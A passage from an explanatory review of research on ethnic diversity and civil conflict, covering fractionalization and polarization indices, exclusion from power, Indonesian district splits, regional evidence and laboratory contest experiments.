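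In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues built a model to forecast which countries would see civil war or another form of serious instability begin two years later. They reported an accuracy of more than 80 percent using only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination against minorities. The model included neither fractionalization nor polarization.

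Later researchers tried to predict the timing of conflicts more precisely. Ward and colleagues (2013) presented a model that forecast conflict for each of the next six months, and reported that it was about as accurate in forecasting as in reproducing the previous ten years. An index that barely changes in forty years cannot show whether a conflict will start in March or September. It could at most help rank countries by underlying risk, and a country's record of recent conflict already provides much of that information.

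Discrimination is the only variable in Goldstone and colleagues' model that directly concerns ethnic groups. It depends on how a government treats particular groups. That treatment can change within a few years while the groups' shares of the population, and therefore the polarization and fractionalization indices, stay the same.

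## Records of individual groups: exclusion from power and division within groups

Fractionalization and polarization indices are based on the sizes of ethnic groups and leave out which groups hold power. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010) criticizes both indices for this and for relying on lists by anthropologists and linguists, which may include groups that play no part in politics. Tanzania is among the most fractionalized countries in the world, yet *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (Wimmer, Cederman and Min 2009) gives it as an example of a country whose politics does not follow ethnic lines.

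### The dispute over minority rule

Cederman and Girardin (2007) made a related objection to F in *Beyond Fractionalization*. They argued that it is implicitly based on individuals from different groups running into each other, and that it does not explain how people organize to fight. Their index, N\*, compares the size of the ethnic group in power with the sizes of the groups it excludes. A country scores high if a small group rules over large excluded ones, and close to zero if the ruling group or coalition includes nearly everyone. They found that civil wars started more often where N\* was high, among 89 countries in Europe, Asia and North Africa.

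Fearon, Kasara and Laitin (2007), in *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*, replied that F does not depend on individuals meeting at random. Suppose the chance of conflict between any two groups is proportional to the product of their population shares. Adding up these products for all pairs of groups gives exactly half of F. This answers the point about individuals, but the calculation still leaves out the government.

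They then reran the analysis of N\* with small changes to the data. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Coefficient of N\* |
|---|---|
| Cederman and Girardin's coding | 1.74 (0.66) |
| Without the four countries under minority rule | 0.68 (2.26) |
| Syria recoded as under minority rule | 0.58 (0.65) |
| Syria recoded, and Lebanon recoded as sharing power | 0.07 (0.76) |

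Cederman and Girardin coded only Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates as having a minority in power, and the first three had civil wars. Dropping these four countries more than triples the standard error, so the second row mainly shows how little evidence the other countries provide. The change to Syria is more damaging because it affects only one country and leaves the standard error unchanged. Cederman and Girardin treated Syria as ruled by a coalition of Sunnis and Alawites, while Fearon and colleagues thought it at least as plausible that the Alawite minority dominated.

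Hindsight may also have affected Lebanon's coding. A 1943 pact divided the country's top offices among its main groups. Fearon and colleagues suspect that if war had not broken out in 1975, researchers would have classified Lebanon as a success for power sharing instead of a case of minority rule.

For a wider test, Fearon and colleagues recorded the ethnicity of the head of state in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. Wars started in 1.5 percent of years when the leader came from the largest group, and in 2.1 to 2.3 percent of years when the leader did not, depending on whether white and mestizo Latin Americans count as one group. In the version most favourable to the theory, the odds of war were 44 percent higher under a minority leader after the usual controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 percent lower to more than double. Fearon and colleagues call the association weak and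 uncertain, but the interval is also too wide to rule out a sizable effect.

Wimmer and colleagues object that a leader's ethnicity is a poor measure of which group holds power. By that measure, Georgians dominated the Soviet Union under Stalin. Fearon and colleagues had anticipated this objection and recoded the most implausible cases, which slightly strengthened the association. The more serious problem is that a leader from the largest group may share power with every other group or with none. Fearon and colleagues test the effect of minority rule, but most excluded groups live under a government led by the largest group.

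### Recording each group's access to power

The Ethnic Power Relations data set, which Wimmer, Cederman and Min built with nearly a hundred country experts, records exclusion directly. It covers 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. A group counts as politically relevant if a political organization claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state deliberately discriminates against its members. For each period, the experts judged how much access each group's representatives had to executive power, meaning the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army.

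By definition, groups that rule alone or nearly alone cannot rebel against the government. Cederman and colleagues report how often conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths began in the name of other groups. In each row, a group-year is one year of one group's history.

| Access to central power | Group-years | Conflicts begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
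| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Excluded, with regional autonomy | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Excluded and powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Excluded through active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared separatist territory | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Cederman and colleagues compare a conflict rate of 0.66 percent for all excluded groups with 0.23 percent for groups in power. The comparison overstates the gap, because their figure for groups in power includes those that could not rebel. The rate among groups that share power is 0.33 percent, so excluded groups fought about twice as often as those groups. Exclusion from the central government seems to matter less if a group has some power in its own region, since groups with regional autonomy fought no more often than groups in the cabinet.

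The gap widens in a regression that controls for the group's size and past conflicts and for the country's income and population. In that regression, excluded groups have 3.4 times the odds of a new conflict (confidence interval 2.0 to 5.7). Excluded groups are probably smaller on average, and small groups rebel less, so the raw comparison understates the difference.

A recent loss of power had a larger effect than exclusion. Groups whose status had fallen in the previous two years had about five times the odds of a new conflict. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to resentment, which leaders can use to mobilize people to regain their former position. Each earlier conflict fought in a group's name since 1946 multiplied the odds by 2.3.

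Even so, most excluded groups stayed at peace. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a group facing active discrimination would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one conflict in thirty years, compared with 10 percent for a junior partner in government.

Larger excluded groups were more likely to rebel. Mayoral and Ray found no overall relationship between group size and conflict, but their data included fights over oil, where small groups have the stronger motive. Wars between an excluded group and the government are more often about political power, so the contest model predicts that larger groups will be more likely to fight them. Cederman and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: large groups have more recruits and money, and excluding a large part of the population looks less legitimate.

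The risk rises less than in proportion to size, however, which is a problem for polarization as a predictor of conflict. Suppose the 45 percent minority in the earlier example splits into nine groups of 5 percent, all of them excluded. By the coefficient for excluded groups, each small group would rebel less often than the single large one, but together the nine would start at least four times as many conflicts. The number of outbreaks would therefore rise along with F while RQ fell. This calculation assumes that every group stays politically active and decides independently whether to rebel, which is doubtful for very small groups. It also doesn't show how large or long the conflicts would be.

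### Fractionalization beside exclusion

Wimmer and colleagues used the same data to compare countries. They measured the excluded groups' share of the politically relevant population, and the number of groups sharing power, which ranged from 1 to 14, the highest being India. They also included linguistic fractionalization, so their regressions show how an index of the F type performs once exclusion is in the model. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. (The excluded share is in logarithms, so the two columns are not on the same scale.)

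| Conflicts that began | Excluded share | Linguistic fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| All, 25 deaths in a year | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.63 (0.32) |
| All, 1,000 deaths in a year | 0.29 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.46) |
| Ethnic only, 25 deaths in a year | 0.32 (0.09) | 1.28 (0.40) |
| Ethnic only, 1,000 deaths in a year | 0.53 (0.14) | 0.26 (0.50) |
| Rebellions by excluded ethnic groups | 0.51 (0.08) | 1.46 (0.45) |
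| Fighting between groups in government | −0.31 (0.18) | 1.11 (1.13) |

The excluded share is significant in every row except the last. Wimmer and colleagues report that raising this share from 6 to 32 percent makes an ethnic conflict 25 percent more likely, an effect about as large as the one they found for income.

They conclude that more diverse countries are not more prone to violent conflict, but their own results are less clear. Fractionalization was strongly significant for smaller ethnic conflicts and for rebellions by excluded groups. When they divided the rebellions by aim, it was significant only for attempts to secede. Their explanation is that governments of countries with many languages never gained firm control over their outer regions. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Another explanation is that more groups means more potential rebels, as in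 the example of the divided minority.

Each additional group in government raised the odds of fighting among the governing groups by about 39 percent, but had no detectable effect on rebellions by groups outside government. Wimmer and colleagues attribute the infighting to shifting alliances, which leave each governing group afraid of losing its share of power. The 39 percent estimate rests on only 19 conflicts.

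Cederman and colleagues suggest that researchers should stop debating whether diversity or polarization breeds conflict and look at who holds power, but these regressions include no measure of polarization. Polarization and exclusion overlap a good deal. In a country with two groups where the larger one rules alone, the excluded share is the minority's share, and RQ rises with it until the groups are equal in size. Some of the effect that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found for polarization could therefore come from excluding large minorities. The two measures do not rise together when a minority rules or when the groups share power, so a regression containing both would have to rely on those countries to separate their effects.

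Kovacic and Zoli (2021), in *Ethnic distribution, effective power and conflict*, tried to build power into the index itself. They weight each group's relative power by the probability that its members interact with other groups. One extreme version defines power as a group's ability to turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so a group with 55 percent of the population holds all the power. Unlike F and RQ, their index responds to majority rule. But it infers power from group sizes, so it would still miss a minority that rules through the army.

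### Which way the causation runs

Conflict may lead governments to exclude groups, rather than the reverse. Cederman and colleagues took precautions against this. When a group's status changed in the year a conflict broke out, they used its status before the outbreak. They also left out years when a war was already under way, and controlled for the group's earlier conflicts and the time since the last one.

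Like Mayoral and Ray, they also compared each group only with other groups in the same country and with itself in other years. The effect of exclusion was then slightly larger (a coefficient of 1.33, compared with 1.21), but this method drops countries that had no ethnic conflict.

None of this accounts for the possibility that rulers shut out the groups they expect to rebel, in which case exclusion would predict rebellion even if it did nothing to cause it. A purge of one group's ministers in the months before a civil war could be a provocation, a response to a plot or both. The bias may also go the other way, if rulers bring the most dangerous groups into government to keep them from rebelling. Fearon and colleagues similarly noted that minorities may reach high office more easily where ethnic hostility is low, which would make minority rule look safer than it is.

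Hindsight could also have biased the experts' judgments of each group's access to power, because they knew which groups had later rebelled and informal influence is open to interpretation. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that they take both a group's access to power and its political relevance as given. Countries such as Tanzania add no ethnic rebellions or excluded groups to the data, so the data cannot be used to explain why ethnicity became political in some diverse countries and not in others.

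### Diversity within groups

Even detailed records of groups treat each group as a unit, although many groups are internally mixed. The Yoruba in Nigeria, for example, share a language but not a religion. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024), in *Getting Religion Wrong*, use an extension of the power data that divides each group into up to three linguistic and three religious segments. Members of the same group also fight each other. In 13 of the 41 civil wars that the political scientist Monica Toft classes as centrally religious, the government and the rebels did not recruit from distinct linguistic or religious groups.

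Internal divisions can also undo a settlement between groups. Ten of the conflicts in Cederman and colleagues' data were attempts to secede in the name of a group that already had a share in government. The rebels were typically radical splinter organizations that rejected a deal their group's representatives had accepted, such as the Albanian rebels in Macedonia. In the contest model, low cohesion reduces fighting, but the model leaves out the possibility that a group splits and part of it fights on.

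In *Diversity and Conflict* (2015, later revised and extended to 2017), Arbatlı, Ashraf and colleagues argue that differences between individuals matter more for conflict than fractionalization or polarization between ethnic groups. They measure these differences by the chance that two people drawn at random carry different versions of a given piece of DNA, which is the formula for F applied to genetic variants. They suggest that people in more genetically varied populations trust each other less and disagree more about what the government should provide.

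Wars kill and displace people, so conflict could alter a population's diversity. To address this, Arbatlı and colleagues use distance from East Africa along prehistoric migration routes as an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause but should have no other connection with the outcome. As humans spread across the world, each group that left to found a new settlement carried only part of its parent population's diversity. Diversity therefore falls with distance from East Africa, and modern wars cannot have changed that distance.

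Migration since 1500 has mixed populations from different continents, so they analyse countries in two ways. The first analysis covers only Africa, Europe and Asia, where most people descend from long-settled populations. The second covers the whole world and uses the migratory distance of each country's original inhabitants as the instrument. They report very similar results from both.

The following estimates compare a country at the 10th percentile of diversity, about the level of South Korea, with one at the 90th, about the level of the Democratic Republic of Congo. They control for ethnic and linguistic fragmentation, geography, institutions, economic development and continent.

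| Outcome | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict under way in a five-year period | 18% | 34% |
| New conflict in a given year | 1% | 4% |
| Fighting between factions of a group in a given year | 6% | 60% |

The effect on incidence is about as large as the one Esteban and colleagues found for P, though over a wider range of countries. The effect on fighting within groups is far larger than any effect in the earlier studies, and neither F nor polarization is designed to predict such fighting.

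The weak point is the assumption that distance from East Africa affects conflict only through diversity, which nobody can test directly. Arbatlı and colleagues consider that routes out of Africa might have led towards land less likely to cause conflict, or that less diverse populations might have settled in safer places. They answer that the routes forked, so the land would have had to become safer along every branch, and they control for many features of geography. Migration might also have selected for particular traits, but they note that average height, weight and skin colour are unrelated to the distance after accounting for latitude. This is limited reassurance, because those three traits have no obvious connection with violence.

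The comparison of South Korea with Congo also requires a large extrapolation. The regressions control for continent, so their estimates for diversity come from differences within continents, but the two countries are on different continents.

The national measure also doesn't isolate diversity within groups, because it includes differences between groups and their shares of the population. To isolate it, Arbatlı and colleagues studied more than 900 ethnic homelands and found more conflict in those of more diverse groups. But they counted conflict within a territory, which can include a united group fighting the government. They also found that diversity increases conflict partly by increasing the number of ethnic groups. If so, controlling for the number or sizes of groups removes part of the effect of diversity, and some of what F measures is a step in the same causal chain rather than a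 rival explanation.

### Identities that respond to conflict

The group people identify with can change within a few years, much faster than genetic diversity, which changes over thousands. Nicholas Sambanis and Moses Shayo, in *Social Identification and Ethnic Conflict* (2013), modelled people who can identify with either their ethnic group or their nation. In their model, people are drawn to a group that has high status and whose members seem similar to themselves. Fighting lowers the nation's status and makes ethnic differences more noticeable, so more people identify with their ethnic group, which makes fighting more likely. Peace can reinforce itself in the same way.

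The same country can therefore settle into peace or into conflict. Sambanis and Shayo also show how a small but powerful set of radicals can tip a peaceful society into conflict, after which even moderates come to identify with their ethnic group.

This could matter a lot for the indices. Suppose half the population descends from each of two peoples, but 80 percent of all citizens identify simply as members of the nation and 10 percent identify with each people. Treating these three identities as groups gives an F of 0.34 and an RQ of 0.58. If violence leads most of those who identified with the nation to take sides, so that 40 percent identify with each people and 20 percent with the nation, F rises to 0.64 and RQ to 0.90, even though nobody has moved or changed ancestry. As with Somalia's clans, a list of groups drawn up after the war could make divisions that the war caused look like a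 cause of the war.

Lists based on descent or language avoid much of this problem, but they would give the country an RQ of 1 both before and after the violence, as if the division always mattered equally. In *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*, Miodownik and Bhavnani (2011) used a computer simulation of two rival groups and found that the effect of minority rule depends partly on how salient ethnic identity is. The Ethnic Power Relations data code political relevance separately for each period, so the list can change over time, but the changes may themselves result from conflict.

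Records of individual groups can distinguish a revolt by a group that has lost power from a struggle between partners in government, which a country's score does not show. Iraq after the 2003 invasion is an example. The population shares of Sunni Arabs, Shia Arabs and Kurds were much the same just before and just after the fall of Saddam Hussein, so F and RQ were too. According to Wimmer and colleagues, former officers and officials of the Sunni-dominated regime then joined clerics, tribal leaders and foreign fighters in a revolt against the new government, while Shia factions competed among themselves for power.

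## Regions and redrawn borders: evidence within countries

Regions of the same country share most of the laws, colonial history and newspaper coverage that can distort comparisons between countries. Governments also sometimes change a region's mix of groups by redrawing its borders or moving people, and Indonesia has done both. Researchers can then compare the same region before and after the change.

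### New districts in Indonesia

After President Suharto resigned in 1998, Indonesia moved power from the capital to its districts. From 2001, district governments controlled public policy except in a few areas such as foreign affairs and monetary policy. Local leaders could apply to split their district, and the number of districts grew from 302 in 1999 to 514 in 2014. The central government encouraged the splits partly because it hoped groups with a district of their own would have less to fight about.

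Bazzi and Gudgeon (2021) found in *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions* that drawing borders along group lines reduced conflict, but that the gains disappeared or even reversed where the new borders increased polarization. An earlier working paper version (Bazzi and Gudgeon 2018) follows 52 districts that had split into 133 by 2014.

Splitting a district changes which groups compete for the same local government, even though nobody moves. Bazzi and Gudgeon measured that change with the 2000 census, in which people named more than 1,000 ethnic groups. They calculated F and P for each original district, then took the population-weighted average for the new districts inside it. They used the 2000 population both times, so people who moved after a split could not affect the scores.

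When a district splits, average fractionalization (F) can only fall or stay the same, but polarization (RQ) can rise. If four equal-sized and equally different groups share a district, F and RQ are both 0.75. If the district splits into two, with two of the groups in each, F falls to 0.50 and RQ rises to 1.

The district of Aceh Tenggara, which was 39 percent Gayo and 33 percent Alas, split off a new district that was 93 percent Gayo, and both fractionalization (F) and polarization (P) fell. In Kotawaringin Timur, several groups lived in the same subdistricts, so no legal border could separate them cleanly. Splitting the district lowered F by 0.07 but raised P by 0.004. That rise is larger than it sounds, because 48 of the 52 districts started with a P of 0.025 or less, a tenth of the maximum. P was presumably so low because most Indonesian languages are related.

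### The timing of the splits

Districts that split may differ from those that never did, so for their main analysis Bazzi and Gudgeon included only districts that split at some point. They compared the change in violence after a split with the change over the same months in districts that did not split at that time. They also allowed each district its own trend.

This comparison would still mislead if districts tended to split when violence was already rising or falling. A national moratorium makes that less likely. From 2004 to 2006 the central government stopped approving new districts, citing the cost and a shortage of staff, while more than 100 proposals were at various stages. Whether a district split before or after the moratorium therefore depended partly on a decision in the capital. Bazzi and Gudgeon checked whether 65 district characteristics predicted the timing of splits. Three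 or four did at the 5 percent level, depending on the measure of timing, about as many as expected by chance.

The moratorium is more useful for estimating the effect of splitting than the effect of polarization. It influenced when districts split, but which of them became more polarized depended on where the groups lived and where local leaders drew the border.

### Violence after a split

The data on violence come from Indonesia's National Violence Monitoring System, whose staff collected more than 2 million images from the archives of about 120 local newspapers. Bazzi and Gudgeon recorded whether each district had any social conflict in a given month, leaving out domestic violence and ordinary crime. Before the splits, 57 percent of months in the original districts had at least one such incident.

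On average, splitting had no detectable effect on the monthly chance of conflict. The estimated change was −0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6 to 4.

The effect depended on how polarization changed. The chance of conflict after a split was 3.6 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation in a district's change in P (standard error 1.8). By these estimates, a split reduced the chance of conflict by about 5 points where the change in P was one standard deviation below average, and raised it by about 2 points where the change was one standard deviation above. The difference between these two effects is barely statistically significant, and judging by the standard errors, neither effect is significant on its own. The 2018 estimates therefore support the claim that polarizing splits turned out worse than others more strongly than the claim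 that homogenizing splits reduced violence.

The change in fractionalization had almost no relationship with conflict (−0.3 points, standard error 1.9). The difference between the two coefficients was not significant (p = 0.17), so this does not establish that polarization mattered more. With only 52 original districts, the estimates are imprecise and sensitive to single districts. Leaving out one district with an extreme fall in polarization raises the estimate for polarization from 3.6 to 5.8 points.

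Badly governed districts might have had more violence for other reasons, and their leaders might also have drawn more polarizing borders. To test this, Bazzi and Gudgeon worked out the legal ways of dividing each district, given that a new district needed at least three adjoining subdistricts. They then replaced the actual change in P with the average change across these possible borders, because local leaders could not influence that average. The estimate was 5.3 points, so the choice of border does not seem to explain the result. Places where groups live intermixed could still differ from other places in ways that affect violence. To account for this, they used an algorithm to choose controls from the 65 characteristics, and the estimate was then 2.8 points and still significant.

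The incidents ranged from burning political posters to serious attacks on supporters of rival parties, according to the American Economic Association's summary *Blossoming borders* (2021). In one, supporters of a mayoral candidate in Maluku Utara destroyed a subdistrict office and two official cars. Bazzi and Gudgeon found that polarization increased the number of months with injuries or property damage, but they found no such effect for deaths. Almost none of this violence resembles the civil wars in the country studies, and nothing in the data shows that it was escalating toward one.

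### Elections for mayor and for parliament

Since 2005, Indonesians have directly elected the heads of their districts, and only one candidate can win each race. (Their titles differ between towns and the countryside, but Bazzi and Gudgeon call them all mayors.) Voters choose the local parliament by proportional representation, so a group that comes second still gets seats. Mayoral election dates vary between districts, while parliamentary elections take place everywhere at once.

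When a district splits, the parent district keeps the old capital and institutions, while the child district has to set up a government from scratch. The table shows the rise in the chance of conflict, in percentage points, in the six months around each kind of election after a split. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Mayoral elections | Parliamentary elections |
|---|---|---|
| Child districts, average change in P | 4.6 (1.7) | 9.1 (8.5) |
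| Child districts, each further standard deviation of P | 3.9 (1.0) | −2.0 (1.6) |
| Parent districts, average change in P | 5.3 (4.6) | 26.6 (7.7) |
| Parent districts, each further standard deviation of P | −1.0 (0.8) | 0.2 (2.9) |

The largest increase in violence in the table came around parliamentary elections in parent districts. Polarization did not add to the violence around those elections, though it clearly did around mayoral elections in child districts. In the child districts, the difference between the two kinds of election is significant (p = 0.004).

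This fits Esteban and Ray's argument that a large minority has the most reason to fight when the winner takes everything. But it doesn't cleanly test the voting rule, because the offices also differ. Mayors have far more control over the budget than local parliaments, and Bazzi and Gudgeon describe the proportional elections as having lower stakes. If Indonesia had elected powerful parliaments and weak mayors, the results might have been quite different.

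The contrast between parent and child districts also suggests that the stakes matter. The first mayor of a child district has to set up and staff as many as 30 new agencies. But parent districts also had more experience running elections, which could have reduced violence even if the stakes had been the same.

Losing an election can have material consequences for a whole group. Bazzi and Gudgeon used satellite images of lights at night to track which villages received electricity, which mayors heavily influence. In some villages, the share of residents belonging to the district's largest group fell after a split. The lit share of these villages' area was later 2.8 percentage points smaller than in villages where the group's share had stayed the same. Before the splits, an average of 16 percent of village area was lit. This is a local form of the exclusion from power that predicts rebellion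 in data on individual groups, although the data do not show that these villages became more violent.

The former district of Sambas, in West Kalimantan, was 52 percent Malay, 15 percent Dayak and 15 percent Chinese, and the region had a history of ethnic violence. After splits in 1999 and 2001, what remained of Sambas was 82 percent Malay, and the new district of Bengkayang was 54 percent Dayak. Elections there became less tense because Malays and Dayaks each accepted the other's right to lead the district where it was dominant.

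The third district, Singkawang, was 37 percent Chinese, 20 percent Malay, 17 percent Dayak and 10 percent Javanese. In 2007 a Chinese candidate unexpectedly became mayor because three Malay candidates split the vote. He angered Malays by building a dragon statue in the city centre and linking their community to pirates. When a Malay candidate won in 2012, Chinese protesters alleged vote-rigging and clashed with security personnel outside the election office.

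Binary polarization would not have predicted this. If the people in smaller groups count as a single group, RQ fell from 0.78 in the undivided district to 0.69 in Singkawang. But Chinese languages are unrelated to the others spoken there, and if only the division between Chinese and everyone else counts, P rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

Several features of Indonesia may have made splitting unusually peaceful. New districts received extra money from the central government, so parent districts lost little and rarely resisted. National law also effectively bans ethnic and regional parties. A new border that takes land or revenue from one group and gives it to another could itself cause conflict. Bazzi and Gudgeon left out Papua, which has a separatist movement, because of problems with its data. They also cite research on Uganda by the political scientist Elliott Green, who argued that creating many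 new districts led to local conflict by changing relations between ethnic groups.

### When people move instead of borders

In the 1980s, the Indonesian government relocated two million migrants from many ethnic groups into hundreds of new communities. In *Unity in Diversity?* (2019), Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues studied how well people in these communities integrated by looking at whether families spoke the national language at home, whether people married outside their group, and what names parents gave their children.

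People integrated more in fractionalized communities, which had many small groups. In polarized communities, which had a few large groups, people integrated less and became more attached to their own ethnic group. Both effects were weaker where groups lived in separate parts of the community. Ethnic conflict, social capital and the provision of public goods followed a similar pattern.

A likely reason is that members of a small group need outsiders as neighbours, trading partners and spouses, while members of a large group can find them within their own group. This supports the assumption in Esteban and Ray's polarization measure that people identify more strongly with larger groups. Identification in these communities also seems to have changed within a generation.

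The study provides some of the clearest evidence that fractionalization and polarization can have opposite effects. But it looked at new settlements, where few people had an ancestral claim to the land or an established patronage network, so small groups may have had more reason to mix than they would in an old city.

Francesco Amodio and Giorgio Chiovelli's *Ethnicity and Violence During Democratic Transitions* (2018) studied how voluntary migration after apartheid changed the ethnic makeup of local areas in South Africa. According to Bazzi and Gudgeon's summary, abrupt increases in local polarization within the black population made conflict worse. Per standard deviation, the effect was about four times as large as the one Bazzi and Gudgeon found for redrawn borders.

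Bazzi and Gudgeon think the South African effect is larger because migration brings in new people and sets natives against newcomers, in addition to any ethnic division. If so, some of the effect is unrelated to polarization. It is also hard to separate polarization from fractionalization in the South African data, because changes in the two indices have a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.38 in Indonesia. The study is good evidence that changes in a local ethnic mix can affect violence in a country very different from Indonesia, but weaker evidence about which index matters.

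### Polarized regions in diverse countries

A country's score can be a poor guide to its regions. Bleaney and Dimico (2017), in *Ethnic diversity and conflict*, give the example of a country with ten equal groups, which has an F of 0.90 and an RQ of only 0.36. If each region contains five of the groups in equal numbers, RQ is 0.64 in every region. If each contains only two, RQ is 1.

The reverse happens in a country with two groups. If the groups are equal in size, national RQ is 1, but if the country has two regions, one 80 percent the first group and the other 80 percent the second, RQ is 0.64 in each region. National polarization therefore tends to understate local polarization in very diverse countries and overstate it in countries with two groups.

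Bleaney and Dimico suggest that polarization causes conflict at whichever level it occurs. Conflict in a very diverse country would then often stay in one region, because people elsewhere live among different groups and are not involved in the dispute. In Turkey, for example, the fighting has mostly been in areas with a substantial Kurdish-speaking population. This could explain why Hegre and Sambanis found that ethnic differences were robustly related to small conflicts but not to civil war.

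Bleaney and Dimico first tested how well the national indices predict whether a country is in conflict, using yearly data from 1945 to 2004. Among countries with an F below 0.5, both indices were strongly related to conflict (z-statistics above 5). Among countries with an F above 0.5, neither was significant, and the coefficient on polarization was negative (z = −1.61). This result is in tension with the 2005 finding, which relied heavily on very diverse countries to show that RQ predicts war better than F. However, the methods differ, because Bleaney and Dimico control for conflict in each of the previous two years, which leaves much less for either index to explain.

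The study had no data on the ethnic makeup of regions, so it used the geographical concentration of minorities as a substitute. The Minorities at Risk project, which tracks politically active minorities around the world, records where each group lives. Three quarters of the minorities had at least half of their members in a single region, and minorities were more concentrated in more fractionalized countries. In Ghana, the Ashanti, the Ewe and the Mossi-Dagomba each had more than 75 percent of their members in one region, while the Tutsi of Rwanda and Burundi were widely dispersed.

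Bleaney and Dimico then estimated which minorities rebelled between 1985 and 2005, and how severe the rebellions were. Concentrated minorities were more likely to rebel, but their rebellions were smaller. In one version of the model, their rebellions were 27.5 percentage points more likely to stay local and 21 points less likely to be civil wars. In another version, the effect of concentration on severity was not significant.

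These results show that concentrated groups tend to fight locally, but not that local polarization is the reason. A concentrated minority may make up nearly all of its region, as the Gayo do in their new district, which makes the region homogeneous rather than polarized. Concentrated groups may also rebel more because they can organize more easily or, as the political scientist Monica Toft argued, because they regard their territory as a homeland they cannot share. The measure is also crude, because it counts every group as concentrated unless it is widely dispersed, which puts 87 percent of observations in the same category.

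Even so, the arithmetic alone shows that the level at which researchers count groups can decide the result. The sensible level is the one at which people compete for the prize. National shares matter in a fight over the presidency, and district shares matter in a fight over a mayor's office. Bazzi and Gudgeon make the same point about the growing number of studies that use very small areas. A village's ethnic mix may affect whether neighbours get along, but it won't help much in predicting a struggle for money that the district government hands out.

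### Fragmentation and inequality in African regions

Ethnic groups in the same region often differ in wealth and schooling as well as language, and people might be fighting over those inequalities rather than ethnic differences. Gershman and Upadhyay (2025), in *Fragmentation or Inequality?*, compared the two explanations across several hundred regions in 35 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. They used censuses and household surveys to measure how much ethnic groups in each region differed in education, assets and access to basic amenities.

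Gershman and Upadhyay compared regions of the same country and found more conflict in those with higher ethnic fractionalization. The relationship was especially strong when they defined groups by older divisions between languages, which agrees with what Esteban and colleagues found for polarization (P) across countries. Inequality between groups was not systematically related to how often conflict occurred or how severe it was. Gershman and Upadhyay conclude that ethnic identity matters more for local conflict than economic differences between groups.

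Their measures of inequality do not cover political power, so the result does not contradict the evidence that groups shut out of government rebel more often. The result also does not show that many small groups are more dangerous than a few large ones. Defining groups by older language divisions merges many small groups into fewer, larger ones. Where only two or three groups remain, F usually rises along with polarization, so struggles between large groups could explain the result.

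## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

In an experiment, the researcher decides how many groups there are, how large each one is and what the winner gets. Country studies have to estimate how public a prize is from proxies such as autocracy and oil, but an experimenter can set it directly. Random assignment to groups also rules out ethnicity and any history of fighting as explanations for differences in behaviour.

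### Contests between individuals

In the standard laboratory contest, players can spend tokens on a chance of winning a prize. Each player's chance equals their share of all the tokens spent, as in the contest model. Nobody gets spent tokens back, and unspent tokens are worth money at the end.

The usual benchmark assumes that players are risk neutral and care only about their own money. If player i spends xᵢ, all the players together spend X and the prize is V, the player expects to gain

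Vxᵢ/X − xᵢ

One more token raises the chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², so it is worth spending more until V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. With n identical players, X is nxᵢ, and therefore

xᵢ = V(n − 1)/n²

If n players compete for a prize worth V, each should spend V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. Two players competing for 100 tokens should spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while ten players should spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

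Total spending as a share of the prize is 1 − 1/n, which equals the fractionalization (F) of a population with n equal groups. The prize is private because only one player can have it, and in the contest model the intensity of conflict over a private prize follows F. An experiment in which more players spend more in total is therefore not evidence against polarization, which should matter when the prize is public.

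Real players spend far more than the benchmark. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that players in the median experiment spent 72 percent more than predicted. For two players and a prize of 100 tokens, that would be 86 tokens in total, almost as much as the theory predicts for ten players. In some experiments, participants lost money on average. People may overspend because they enjoy winning for its own sake, make mistakes or want to finish ahead of the others.

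Even so, Sheremeta reports that experiments support most of the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers spending, including the "size effect", the predicted response to the number of contestants. The theory seems to predict changes in spending better than the amount people spend.

### Contests between groups

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, compared contests between individuals with contests between groups. A group's spending was the sum of what its members spent, and every member of the winning group received the full prize. This made the prize public. (Sheremeta's review says that the winners split the prize, but then the predicted spending would fall as groups grew, whereas Abbink and colleagues predicted no change.)

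Selfish members count only their own gain, so two groups of four should spend no more than two individuals competing with each other would, a quarter of the prize on each side. But the groups spent much more than the individuals, who also spent more than predicted. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reports that spending in this experiment and a similar one by Ahn and colleagues was up to five times the prediction, with very little free riding.

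We can roughly estimate the groups' cohesion, α, from these figures. Members of a fully cohesive group of four (α = 1) would count the gain to all four and spend four times the selfish amount, so cohesion alone can't explain spending five times as much. But people also overspend when they have no group to help. If players in groups overspend by the same 72 percent, an α of about 0.6 would explain the fivefold spending.

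When Abbink and colleagues let members punish others in their own group, spending rose to as much as nine times the prediction. Full cohesion and the usual overspending would together raise it to only about seven times the prediction. Punishment is a fairly direct way to raise α, and it made the conflict more intense, as the contest model predicts. Members also spent more than was good for their own group.

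Talking within a group has a similar effect. Several experiments found that it improves cooperation among members, and Cason and colleagues found that groups keep choosing to talk among themselves even though this makes competition fiercer and lowers their earnings. When rival groups could talk to each other, conflict sometimes disappeared.

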